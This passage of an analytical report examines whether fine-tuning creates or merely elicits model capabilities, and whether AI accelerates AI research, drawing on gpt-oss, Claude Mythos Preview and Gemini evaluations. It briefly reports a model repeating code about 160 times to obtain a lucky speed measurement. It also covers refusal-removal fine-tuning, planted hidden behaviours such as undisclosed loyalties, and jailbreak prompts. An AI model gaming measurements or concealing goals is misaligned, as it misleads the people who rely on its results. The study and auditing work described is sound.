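2. For biology, they trained it further with a web browser and specialist data, including laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors.
3. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking competition problems and kept the professional-level ones for the final test.

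On one biology test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After further training, it beat the human expert baseline. To tell how much of that rise was new skill, Wallace and colleagues needed a version trained only not to refuse, so they made one. They attribute the gains during the full training partly to fewer refusals and partly to greater skill in biology. The fully trained model still fell short of the experts at debugging laboratory protocols.

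OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach the "High" level of risk in either field. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

Such a test could provide a useful baseline for later claims. If someone fine-tunes gpt-oss and the result is no better at biology than OpenAI's worst-case version, they have not made the model more capable in biology than a well-funded attacker already could have. But worst-case fine-tuning includes teaching the model, so the baseline doesn't show what the model could do before it was modified.

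OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with other open models but did not give them the same fine-tuning or tools. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this underestimates the other models' capabilities. The underestimate makes gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was, so it can't explain OpenAI's finding that the advance was small. Weak elicitation of gpt-oss itself would be a much bigger problem, because it would make the release look safer than it was.

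METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method. Seven of its 17 recommendations were about how to bring out more of the model's capability. For example, it asked OpenAI to train on data closer to the protocol test and to distinguish failures caused by refusals from those caused by a lack of skill. OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17, and METR judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six urgent ones.

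METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for "High" capability. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance but did not share them. Outsiders can't tell how close the model came to those thresholds, just as they can't judge an equivalence test without knowing its margin. The review was also limited. METR could recommend only what OpenAI could do within 14 business days, worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model.

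Wallace and colleagues also suggest that reducing the biology data in gpt-oss's pretraining had no substantial effect. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets, but the model did about as well at biology as o4-mini, which had similar general ability and no such reduction. This is weak evidence, because the two models may differ in many other ways. The result also doesn't conflict with the experiments of O'Brien and colleagues, who removed nearly all the relevant text instead of about half.

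### When bringing out a skill is an effect

Suppose the developer succeeds, and shows that its earlier model could write the same exploits once in 1,000 attempts. The fine-tuned model writes them 96% of the time. The effect of the fine-tuning then depends on how many attempts the outcome allows:

*one attempt: 96% − 0.1% ≈ 96 points*

*10,000 attempts: 100% − 99.995% ≈ 0 points.*

Both results are correct. The defence holds for someone who can afford 10,000 attempts and can tell which ones succeeded. For everyone else, the fine-tuning made a rare success reliable. If each attempt costs $5, the average cost of a working exploit falls from $5,000 to just over $5.

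Whether a user can recognise a successful attempt matters as much as what the attempts cost. An attacker can run an exploit and see whether it works. A novice who receives 1,000 different laboratory protocols, one of them correct, cannot quickly tell which one it is and is hardly better off than with none. A latent skill in biology is therefore much less useful to a user than one in hacking, even if both have the same pass@1,000.

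The defence that a capability already existed can be weak, as the Firefox results for Anthropic's models show. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally wrote a working exploit, so someone could describe Claude Mythos Preview's far higher count as greater reliability at something the older model could already do. But the difference was large enough to be part of the reason Anthropic withheld the new model.

The defence also implies that any safety test showing the earlier model lacked the skill was wrong, which is awkward for the developer, who may have relied on that test when deciding to release the model.

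Whether the skill was latent does affect what the developer should do next. If the fine-tuning taught the skill, withholding the fine-tuned version keeps the skill from people who can't do similar training. If fine-tuning only brought the skill out, a few examples may be enough for someone else to do the same, as one label was in the toy case. In that case, withholding the new version achieves very little if the earlier model's weights are already public. If the weights are private, the developer can still prevent most users from fine-tuning the model, and those users may gain access to the skill only because the developer chose to fine-tune it.

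## Evidence from inside the model

Test scores often cannot show whether fine-tuning created a skill or brought out one the model already had. Interpretability researchers try to find out by studying the computation inside the model. If the model uses the same internal mechanism for a task before and after fine-tuning, fine-tuning probably did not create the skill.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For each token, a layer takes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, and adds its output to it. Attention heads produce some of that output by carrying information from earlier tokens, and neurons produce the rest by transforming the information at a single token. Activations are the numbers these parts produce on a given text, and a circuit is a group of parts that together perform a task.

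Finding the same circuit in a model before and after fine-tuning is evidence that fine-tuning did not create the capability, but fine-tuning may still have had an effect.

### Skills that only seemed to disappear

Early evidence came from small models with very simple tasks. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained models to count how often a letter, mostly *a*, occurs in a string. They then fine-tuned the models to count *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, *b* always occurred one more time than *a*, so a model could get the right answer by counting *a* as before and adding one.

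Models that had rarely practised counting *b* seem to have learned to do it through a thin layer of changes, which Jain and colleagues call a wrapper. Removing just 5 to 15 neurons made the models better at counting *a* again and worse at counting *b*.

The researchers also retrained the fine-tuned models to count *a*. Models with plenty of early training on *b* recovered the old skill within 100 to 1,000 steps, while models with little took about 3,000. A comparison model that had to learn the skill from scratch took 4,500 steps and needed a higher learning rate.

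The pattern held in models that write short children's stories. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned one such model to avoid plot twists, until only 12% of its stories had one. A control model that had never trained on twists also used them in 12% of its stories. After 30 steps of training to write twists, the fine-tuned model used them in 56% of its stories and the control model in 31%. The fine-tuned model had evidently kept much of its ability to write twists.

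Fine-tuning sometimes taught these models something new. With a high enough learning rate and data in which the shortcut sometimes failed, even models with little early practice learned to count *b* properly. The learning rates in these experiments were 10 to 100 times lower than in pretraining, and long reinforcement learning may change a frontier model much more.

### An old circuit with new heads

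In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) looked for a circuit in the language model Llama-7B. The model read a description of seven boxes and had to name the object in one of them. It got 66% right. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic got 82%, although their training did not involve boxes.

The researchers found 72 attention heads in the original model that scored 66% on their own, with average values in place of the other heads' outputs. The same 72 heads scored 73% in one of the fine-tuned models, called Goat-7B. We can describe this result in two ways:

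*share of the full score = 73/82 = 89%*

*share of the gain = (73 − 66)/(82 − 66) = 44%.*

More than half of the gain needed heads outside the old circuit. This second figure is more relevant to where the gain came from than the first, which Prakash and colleagues report. The first figure makes the old circuit seem to explain nearly everything because the original model already reached 80% of Goat-7B's score before fine-tuning.

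When the researchers searched the fine-tuned models separately, they found circuits of 175 heads that included nearly all of the original heads. The extra heads did the same jobs as the original ones, so fine-tuning can fairly be described as enhancing an existing mechanism, though it also added about a hundred heads. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports a similar strengthening after training on the tested task itself: removing groups of the original heads did much more damage after fine-tuning than before.

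### Patching activations between versions

Activation patching copies activations recorded in one run of a model into another run. Researchers usually use one model and two different inputs. *Weight Patching* (2026) describes the variant relevant here, which keeps the input the same and copies activations between two versions of the model. The direction of copying determines what the test can show.

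| Copy activations from | Into | Informative result | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fine-tuned model | The earlier model | The earlier model gains the skill | Whether the copied part is sufficient |
| The earlier model | The fine-tuned model | The fine-tuned model loses the skill | Whether the copied part is necessary |

Prakash and colleagues raised the original model's score to that of the fine-tuned models by copying in the fine-tuned models' outputs from only the heads that fetch the object's name. Those outputs were therefore sufficient for the gain, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the heads come at the end of the circuit, where their outputs already carry the results of the earlier parts.

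A patch can also work for reasons unrelated to the mechanism being tested. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) therefore compares each patch with two controls. One copies activations from a prompt with the same rule but different tokens, and the other patches the same number of randomly chosen heads. The real patch must have a larger effect than either control.

In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) copied the KV cache, a stored record of earlier tokens that a model consults as it writes each new one, between fine-tuned models and their earlier versions. They tested both directions on 12 tasks and three models with up to 8 billion parameters. Habits such as always answering in German mostly appeared in the earlier model when it used the fine-tuned model's cache, and mostly vanished from the fine-tuned model when it used the earlier model's cache. The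 same was roughly true of harmful tendencies. After training on bad medical advice, one model gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The earlier model did so 4.8% of the time with the fine-tuned model's full cache and never without it.

By contrast, capabilities such as extracting records from text or converting Hungarian spelling into sounds mostly failed to transfer, and the fine-tuned model usually kept them when it used the earlier model's cache. They depended on the new weights the model used while writing its answer. An auditor who patched only the cache would see almost no effect and might wrongly conclude that the fine-tuning had added no skill.

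Patching can mislead in the other direction by damaging the model. In one of the capability tasks, giving the fine-tuned models a cache made entirely by the earlier model caused 17% to 41% of answers to collapse into repetition, so a lower score in that test doesn't prove that the fine-tuned cache was necessary. The results also depend on how the models were trained, since those trained at higher learning rates relied less on their cache.

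### Comparing the features of two versions

A crosscoder is a separate program that learns to describe the activations of two models with one shared dictionary of features. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a concept, such as a request for harmful instructions. The crosscoder learns how strongly each feature appears in each model. A feature with zero strength in the model before fine-tuning looks like one that fine-tuning created.

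*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. A standard crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat version, but most were artifacts. The crosscoder's training penalises feature use, so it can set a weak feature to zero even though the concept is present. It can also represent one concept with different features in the two models. A crosscoder that keeps only the strongest features for each batch of text largely avoided both problems.

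Those artifacts make fine-tuning seem to have created more new features than it did. Changes that a crosscoder misses are a bigger concern for a safety team. To measure how much their crosscoder captured, Minder and colleagues added the chat version's features to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. This closed 59% of the gap between the two models' predictions over whole answers, and 78% over the first few words. Over whole answers, the part of the activations that the crosscoder missed closed slightly more of the gap than its features did.

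Adding features in this way only partly tests sufficiency, because the later layers already come from the fine-tuned model. A list of features alone tests neither necessity nor sufficiency. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in new situations. This is a serious limitation for a developer who wants to prove that the model had a skill before fine-tuning.

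### How much fine-tuning contributes to an answer

Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, split each layer's output into a part from pretraining and a part from fine-tuning. They run a prompt through the fine-tuned model and, at every layer, also feed its hidden state x into the same layer of the base model:

*P = output of the base model's layer on x*

*F = output of the fine-tuned model's layer on x − P.*

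P and F add up exactly to what the fine-tuned layer does. The tuning contribution, or TuCo, compares their totals over all layers at the last token of the prompt:

*TuCo = ‖sum of F‖ / (‖sum of P‖ + ‖sum of F‖),*

where ‖ ‖ is the size of a list of numbers, found by adding up their absolute values. If the fine-tuning total has size 2 and the pretraining total has size 8, TuCo is 0.2.

In most models tested, TuCo was higher for chat prompts than for ordinary web text. It was usually lower for prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and lower still when those prompts succeeded. TuCo therefore seems to capture some of the influence of fine-tuning.

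Fine-tuning can have a large effect on an answer even when TuCo is low. Suppose fine-tuning slightly changes layer 3, and this triggers a circuit from pretraining in layer 20. The circuit's large output counts as pretraining, because the base model's layer 20 would respond to that hidden state in the same way. TuCo would be close to zero even if the model could not have given the answer without fine-tuning.

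Nuti and colleagues prove a limit on how far apart the two models' final hidden states can be. But the limit depends on the largest ratio at any layer, not just on the final total. It also contains the factor (1 + s)ᴸ, where L is the number of layers and s measures how sensitive the base model's layers are to their input. With 32 layers and s = 1, that factor is about 4 billion, so in practice the limit gives little assurance that the final states are close.

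TuCo measures size, so it tests neither necessity nor sufficiency. Nuti and colleagues came closer to a causal test by multiplying F by a number between 0.75 and 1.25 at every layer. Choosing the best multiplier for each subject raised scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by an average of 1.0 to 2.7 points, depending on the model. Reducing F partly tests necessity. The full test sets F to zero, which restores the base model, so it is equivalent to an ordinary comparison run.

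### The layers behind Qwen's gains

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* applies tests of this kind to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had improved at mathematics after training on random or wrong rewards. It focuses on questions the model got wrong before this training and right afterwards. Patching suggested that the neurons in layers 18 to 20 trigger the recall of memorised answers and that layers 21 and 22 adapt to that signal.

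The researchers then swapped weights instead of activations. To test whether the trained weights in some layers were necessary, they reset those layers to their original weights. To test whether those trained weights were sufficient, they kept them and reset all the other layers.

| Version of the model | MATH-500 questions | MinervaMath questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78% | 50% |
| Trained on spurious rewards | 98% | 88% |
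| Trained, with layers 18–20 reset | 86% | 72% |
| Trained, with layers 21–22 reset | 92% | 78% |
| Only layers 18–20 trained | – | 42% |
| Only layers 21–22 trained | 80% | 32% |
| Only layers 18–22 trained | – | 46% |

Resetting layers 18 to 20 removed 12 of the 20 points gained on MATH-500 and 16 of the 38 gained on MinervaMath, so about half of the gain depended on the changes in those layers. Those changes alone produced none of the gain on MinervaMath, where every model made by putting trained layers into the original did worse than the original. Combining the layers this way may have damaged the models, because the trained layers had adapted to each other.

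On LiveMathBench, a test the model is unlikely to have memorised, resetting the same layers left the score at 70%. The researchers also suppressed 50 neurons in layer 19 whenever a detector flagged a question as probably memorised. This removed 19 of 128 newly correct answers on MATH-500 but changed nothing on LiveMathBench or AIME 2025.

This makes it more likely that the spurious rewards led the model to recall stored answers, but some of the evidence is weak. The study treats a question as leaked if the model went from wrong to right, which partly assumes the conclusion. The original model also scored 78% on MATH-500 questions that the researchers had chosen because it had earlier got them wrong. It could probably already answer many of those questions, and had missed them by chance or because of some difference in the test set-up.

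### Why a search can come up empty

The model still gave 109 of its 128 newly correct MATH-500 answers when those neurons were suppressed. It may not have memorised those 109 answers, or it may have recalled them through another pathway.

Language models often have such backups. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes cases in which researchers disabled one attention layer and another compensated. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda found similar compensation when they removed single attention heads from models of various families and sizes. The amount varied a lot between prompts. It was usually less than the loss but sometimes exceeded it.

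The problem of redundant causes can also arise inside a single model. Suppose fine-tuning creates an attention head that adds 6 points to the invented developer's exploit score, but other parts of the model make up 4 points when someone removes it. Removing the head then lowers the score by only 2 points, which might fall within the developer's margin.

An auditor may also look in the wrong place. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, argue that when a task is new to a model, the neurons that seem important before fine-tuning are very different from those that matter afterwards. They try to predict the later ones in advance. A short trial run, on 1% of the data and at 1% of the usual learning rate, shows which way training will move the weights. They then estimate how much each neuron will matter:

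*later effect ≈ present effect + ½ × (slope now + slope at the end) × distance.*

The slope is how quickly the neuron's effect changes as the weights move. A neuron with an effect of 0.1 now, slopes of 0.2 and 0.4 (averaging 0.3), and a distance of 3 would have a later effect of 0.1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.0. Nobody knows the right distance beforehand, so Chen and colleagues try ten values and average the results.

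The predictions were tested by training only the 20% of neurons that ranked highest, which produced a model that scored 98.8% on arithmetic problems. Training the neurons that mattered most in the original model gave only 55.8%, not much better than the 43.8% from a random choice. A search that starts from the original model's circuit could therefore easily miss a new mechanism. This evidence is indirect, since the best neurons to train need not be the ones the fine-tuned model relies on. The method has also mainly been useful for tasks with very short answers. It ranks neurons relative to each other, so it cannot show that fine-tuning will create no new mechanism.

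The size of the change in the weights is also an unreliable guide to whether training caused a gain. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning, adjusting only 13 numbers (26 bytes). Its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 76% to 91%. Elsewhere, the paper lists 88.2% for the same untrained model, so much of that gain may come from prompting or answer format. But in a separate experiment, training 13 numbers raised the average score on six maths tests from 40.3% to 50.1%, while training all 7.6 billion weights raised it to 55.2%.

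Each of the 13 trained numbers shifts many weights at once, in directions fixed before training. But together they take up only 26 bytes, far too little to store the solutions to hundreds of problems, so the model must already have had most of what it needed. A tiny update is therefore decent evidence that fine-tuning did not teach a skill from scratch, but it is not evidence that fine-tuning had only a small effect on the skill.

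### Measuring how often a method misses

How much an empty search should reassure an auditor depends on how often the method misses a mechanism that is there. Suppose the auditor starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that fine-tuning built a new mechanism. If the method misses 40% of real mechanisms and raises a false alarm in 10% of cases without one, then after it finds nothing the chance is

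*(0.5 × 0.4)/(0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 31%.*

With a miss rate of 5%, the chance would fall to about 5%.

Researchers could measure the miss rate by planting capabilities. They might fine-tune some models on an invented programming language, so that they know fine-tuning built the skill, and give other models similar training without the language. A separate team would search all the models without knowing which had been taught the language. If researchers planted 59 skills this way and the team found them all, we could be 95% confident that the miss rate for skills of that kind was below 5%.

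The closest existing tests plant behaviours, not capabilities. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tests an improved crosscoder on ten models with known fine-tuned changes. In all ten, the crosscoder found at least one feature that was shown to affect the behaviour. Three older settings or methods did so in only 6, 4 and 4 of the ten. The paper mislabels these misses as false positives. Even success on all ten models is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 26%.

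*AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret political loyalties, that the models do not disclose when asked. An AI agent tried to uncover the behaviours with different sets of tools. Tools for examining the model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only send prompts and collect the answers. Its success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour.

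A planted behaviour may not take hold, leaving little to detect. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models and kept the 7 that showed the behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model. The paper's own detection method worked on all 7. This result may make the method look better than it is, because faint behaviours are probably the hardest to detect, though including the other 6 models might have made it look worse than it is.

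These miss rates may not apply to capabilities. In Loos and Eberle's experiments, habits and harmful tendencies mostly showed up in the cache, but skills mostly did not. So a method that finds every planted loyalty could still miss a newly learned way to write exploits.

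## Inferring causes from a trend in capability scores

Developers can also look for causes in the pace of progress. If a new model is much better than the trend in earlier models predicts, something may have sped progress up. Anthropic looked for such a speedup in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, with AI itself as the suspected cause. Anthropic's researchers use Claude models in their work, and models that help build better models could start a feedback loop.

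Under Anthropic's safety policy, a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by achieving two years of progress in one.

Anthropic found that Mythos Preview's gains were above the earlier trend, but attributed them to human research and concluded that the model was below the threshold. This no-effect claim is about how researchers developed the model, unlike the one about cyber training, which is about what the model trained on. Anthropic was less confident in its conclusion about the threshold than it had been for any earlier model. It had previously relied on research tasks that its models could not do, but Mythos Preview did so well on them that Anthropic could no longer use them to rule anything out.

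### One score for each model

To measure the trend, Anthropic adapted an index from Epoch AI that combines many tests into one score. The index uses item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. It gives each model a capability C and each test a difficulty D, and chooses them so that the following formula predicts the actual results as closely as possible:

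*expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D))),*

where a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model scores 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its capability. Not every model has to take every test. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal.

The index is least precise for the best models. If a is 1, a model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%, and a model 1 point above it scores 73%. Going from 4 to 5 points above adds only about one percentage point. Most of Anthropic's tests were too easy for Mythos Preview, so its place on the index is uncertain.

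### Where the trend bends

Anthropic plotted the index against time for its own models, keeping only those that set a new record for the company. It then fitted two straight lines, one for the period before a chosen model, called the breakpoint, and one for the period after it. The slope ratio compares them:

*slope ratio = points gained per year after the breakpoint / points gained per year before it.*

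A ratio of 2 means that the pace has doubled. Anthropic tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint. With Claude Opus 4.5, the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With Claude Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a ratio of about 4.3.

This choice matters a lot if the threshold is a doubling. An acceleration by a factor of 1.86 would fall just short even if AI had caused all of it. A factor of 4.3 is more than twice the threshold, so the conclusion would depend on how much of the acceleration came from AI.

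The higher ratio depends mainly on two models that came out 61 days apart. Over such a short period, a one-point error in the gain changes the later slope by about 6 points a year and the ratio by about 0.4.

It also depends on when Anthropic chose to announce the model. Anthropic later put the earlier trend at 13.6 points a year and Mythos Preview at 5.8 points above it:

*5.8 / 13.6 ≈ 0.43 years, or about five months ahead of the trend.*

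If Anthropic had held the same model back until September and released nothing better in the meantime, the model's score would have been on the old trend line, and the trend would not have bent.

Another problem is the choice of tests, which Anthropic calls the greatest uncertainty. The error bars come from refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the tests. But every refit draws on the same collection, so if that collection contains too many tests of the skills in which Mythos Preview improved most, all 100 scores will be too high. Anthropic writes that the ratio was relatively stable when it removed groups of tests and models, but that the size of the bend varied significantly with the data and the method. So there probably was a bend, but its measured size is not very reliable.

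### The case against AI assistance

Anthropic gives four reasons to think that the bend does not reflect a doubling of progress due to AI. Only one, interviews with staff, is direct evidence about what caused the gain. The others mostly concern how to read the trend and whether Mythos Preview itself speeds up research.

#### Interviews with researchers

Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances it had identified as the source of the gain. It reports that they made these advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence but also the hardest to support in public, because the research details are sensitive. It gave external reviewers more information. METR and Epoch AI both tested the model before release, but the system card does not report any outside assessment of what caused the gain.

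Researchers are well placed to know whether a model gave them an idea, but much less able to judge what would have happened without AI. They would have to guess how many experiments they would have skipped and how much later their colleagues would have finished the software they needed. They may also prefer to take the credit themselves.

The interviews covered only the gains that Anthropic could identify, and Anthropic does not say how many of the 5.8 points those gains explain. Other AI models also contributed by generating some of the text Mythos Preview trained on, but a researcher might not think of that as help with research.

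Anthropic could check the interviews against chat logs and code records from the time. It could also train a smaller model without the advances to estimate how much the advances added. Even then, it would not know whether the researchers would have made the same advances without AI.

#### A measure that looks backwards

Anthropic also points out that Mythos Preview could not have helped with research finished before it existed, so if AI did cause the bend, earlier models were responsible. This is mostly right, although staff had an early version from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, and may have used it to finish the final version.

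The argument shows that the bend is poor evidence about Mythos Preview's own effect on research, but it doesn't rule out that AI contributed to the bend. It also isn't very reassuring, because if weaker models had already doubled the pace of progress, a stronger one would presumably do even more.

#### Fourfold productivity

Technical staff estimated how many times more productive they were with Mythos Preview than they would be without AI, and the geometric mean of their answers was about four. Anthropic estimates that this gain less than doubles the overall rate of progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It thinks that doubling the rate would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large, or about forty times the productivity staff would have without AI.

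A simple model shows what this assumes:

*progress multiplier = (productivity multiplier)ᵉ,*

where e is the elasticity, or how strongly progress responds to researchers' output. If a fortyfold increase in productivity doubles progress, e is about 0.19, and a fourfold increase speeds progress up by only about 30%. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated instead that a fourfold increase would speed progress up by a factor of about 1.75. In the same model, that makes e about 0.4, and productivity would have to rise less than sixfold to double progress. Both estimates are below the threshold, but Anthropic's leaves a wide margin and Greenblatt's hardly any.

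The fourfold figure is also rough. According to Anthropic's later system card for Claude Opus 4.7, it came from an informal, opt-in poll on the company's Slack, with 130 responses. People chose from a list of answers, and the question gave an example that may have influenced them. Enthusiastic users may also have been more likely to respond.

The figure looks more alarming than it should because it is relative to having no AI. Earlier models were already helping staff, and the old trend includes that help. If those models had already doubled productivity, Mythos Preview only doubled it again, which would speed up progress by about 14% at an elasticity of 0.19.

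#### Claims that shrank

In the first weeks of internal use, some staff claimed that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. Anthropic followed up on each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller or different than first thought. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a human's plan.

This is useful evidence against a few spectacular discoveries having caused the gain. But Anthropic acknowledges that it looked only at positive claims. Checking only the claims that seem impressive will usually reveal that some were exaggerated, and will miss any contributions that nobody noticed. Thousands of small improvements to code could speed up research without any of them looking like a breakthrough.

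A separate survey of 18 people had a similar problem. One person thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with those respondents, as they had for the previous model. Talking only to people who said yes could hardly raise the count, so Anthropic would also need to question those who said no.

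Anthropic based its overall conclusion mainly on its daily experience that the model was not close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones, rather than on the trend or the surveys. In one example, the model finished speeding up a piece of code and then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeating the same code to get a lucky measurement. This suggests poor scientific judgement, but such a model can still save researchers a lot of time.

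### When a steady trend is reassuring

Anthropic argues that if overall progress has not accelerated, we can be reasonably sure that AI has not accelerated it. A steady trend would then be enough to rule out an AI effect, without interviews or surveys. This inference works only if nothing else slowed progress at the same time. If AI doubled the pace while slower growth in computing power or a shortage of new ideas halved it, the two effects would cancel and the trend would look steady.

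Anthropic assumes that research effort brings diminishing returns. If so, even a steady trend requires growing effort, and some of that growth may come from AI. Without AI, the trend might have flattened. The developer therefore needs to know what the trend would have been without AI, and it cannot infer this from the old trend.

A real acceleration takes time to show up in the scores. At 13.6 points a year, doubling the pace would add only about 2.3 extra points in two months and 6.8 in six. A small gap could easily be measurement error, so an unchanged trend soon after researchers adopt a new model is weak evidence of whether the model is helping them.

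### Interrupted time series

Researchers who study laws and public health programmes have a standard method for this sort of problem, called an interrupted time series. They measure an outcome many times before and after a change, such as a ban on smoking in restaurants. They extend the earlier trend to estimate what would have happened without the change, then compare that with what did happen:

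*outcome = starting level + old slope × time + jump + change in slope × time since the change.*

The last two terms apply only after the change. A jump is a one-time shift, after which the outcome continues at the old pace. A change in slope makes the gap between the outcome and the old trend grow over time.

This distinction matters for Mythos Preview because training one unusually large model would probably produce a jump, while a feedback loop should change the slope. If the model's 5.8 points above the old trend were a jump, a record-setting model six months later would still be about 5.8 points above it. If they came from a steeper slope that began with Opus 4.6, the later model would be about 23 points above it. In April there was only one model after Opus 4.6, so both explanations fitted the scores equally well.

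The table shows how Anthropic's analysis compares with a good interrupted time series.

| A good study has | Anthropic's trend had |
|---|---|
| A date for the change, set before looking at the outcome | Gradual adoption of AI, and three possible breakpoints |
| Many measurements before and after the change | Eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 and one after it |
| No other important change at the same time | New human research, and probably a larger model |
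| A comparison series that the change did not affect | None |

A comparison series helps to deal with other changes. Suppose Anthropic's pace rises from 14 to 28 points a year after its researchers adopt a new model. Over the same period, the pace of a rival that does not use the model rises from 14 to 21. Better chips or newly published ideas might explain the rival's gain and half of Anthropic's:

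*effect of the new model = (28 − 14) − (21 − 14) = 7 points a year.*

Anthropic's index already includes models from other developers, so Anthropic could plot such a series. But few tests and models link the internal data to the public data, which makes comparisons between companies less reliable.

A bigger problem is that every large AI developer now uses AI in its research. If AI also sped up the rival, subtracting the rival's gain would leave only the extra benefit of Anthropic's own model, which could be far smaller than the total effect of AI that Anthropic wants to measure.

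Anthropic could make a cleaner comparison by randomly assigning some of its research projects to go without the newest model for a few months. That would probably be expensive, and it would measure progress on projects, not the pace of the whole company. It would still give much better evidence than asking people how productive they feel.

### What came after April

Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7. According to its system card, Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above the trend that ended with Opus 4.6, within the usual error. Whatever raised Mythos Preview by 5.8 points did not raise Opus 4.7 by as much. This is consistent with much of the gain coming from something specific to Mythos Preview, such as its size.

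It is tempting to conclude that Mythos Preview did not speed up Anthropic's research. But staff had been using it for only 51 days when Opus 4.7 came out. If it had doubled the pace from the first day, the extra gain would have been

*13.6 × 51/365 ≈ 1.9 points.*

A result of 1.0 does not distinguish well between no extra gain and an extra 1.9 points. Also, much of the work on Opus 4.7 was probably finished before Mythos Preview was available.

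Opus 4.7 did not affect the slope ratio either, because Anthropic counts only record-setting models and Mythos Preview had a higher score. Under this rule, the ratio is slow to show a return to the old trend after one exceptional model.

Anthropic later tried to measure AI's part in its research more directly. Its September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, proposes that developers track how much of their research AI does. Anthropic estimated that Claude led about 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

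A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic made the estimate:

1. It collected about 15,000 research and development tasks from internal records, mostly from July, and sorted them into 378 detailed types.
2. Claude investigated how staff did this work and how much AI was involved.
3. A separate Claude model rated the work on a scale that ran from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

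Roughly, Claude leads a task if it does most of the work from a general instruction while a human supervises. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

The February figure gives some support to the April claim. If Claude led less than 1% of the work shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, AI-led research probably did not cause the bend. But AI can speed up work without leading it, and the published February figure does not measure that speedup.

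The August figure doesn't reveal how much faster research was going. Suppose the percentages refer to working time. If Claude finished its 26% instantly and made no difference to the rest, the work would go 1/0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. If it also doubled the speed of the 64% on which it collaborated, the work would go about 2.4 times as fast:

*1 / (0.64/2 + 0.10) ≈ 2.4.*

The same 26% could therefore mean that researchers' speed less than doubled or more than doubled. Overall progress would speed up less than the researchers did if experiments still had to wait for computing power.

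Another weakness is that Claude rates its own involvement, and the model doing the rating may make mistakes similar to those of the model doing the work. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and check such measurements. They could also examine the evidence behind the interviews, if Anthropic let them publish their conclusions.

Anthropic expects its figures to change if developers agree to slow down frontier AI, as its chief executive has urged. An agreement would also make it much harder to rule out an AI effect from a steady trend, because the slowdown could hide a large contribution from AI.

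### Google DeepMind's two statements

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) concluded that AI research and development had not accelerated significantly from end to end. The company's internal capability index had risen steadily. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, and Google attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

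Like Anthropic, Google treated a steady trend as evidence against an AI effect and attributed an exceptional model to other causes. More computing power is a plausible explanation and fairly easy to test. Google could use earlier models to estimate how much the extra computing power should have raised Argon's score, then see how much of the gain remained unexplained. Organisational investment is harder to measure and could even include better AI tools for researchers.

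In a *Financial Times* interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Faisal (2026) writes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that AI now helps researchers design models, adjust their settings, generate training data and find bugs. Kavukcuoglu credited this with faster releases and better models, but did not claim that the process runs on its own.

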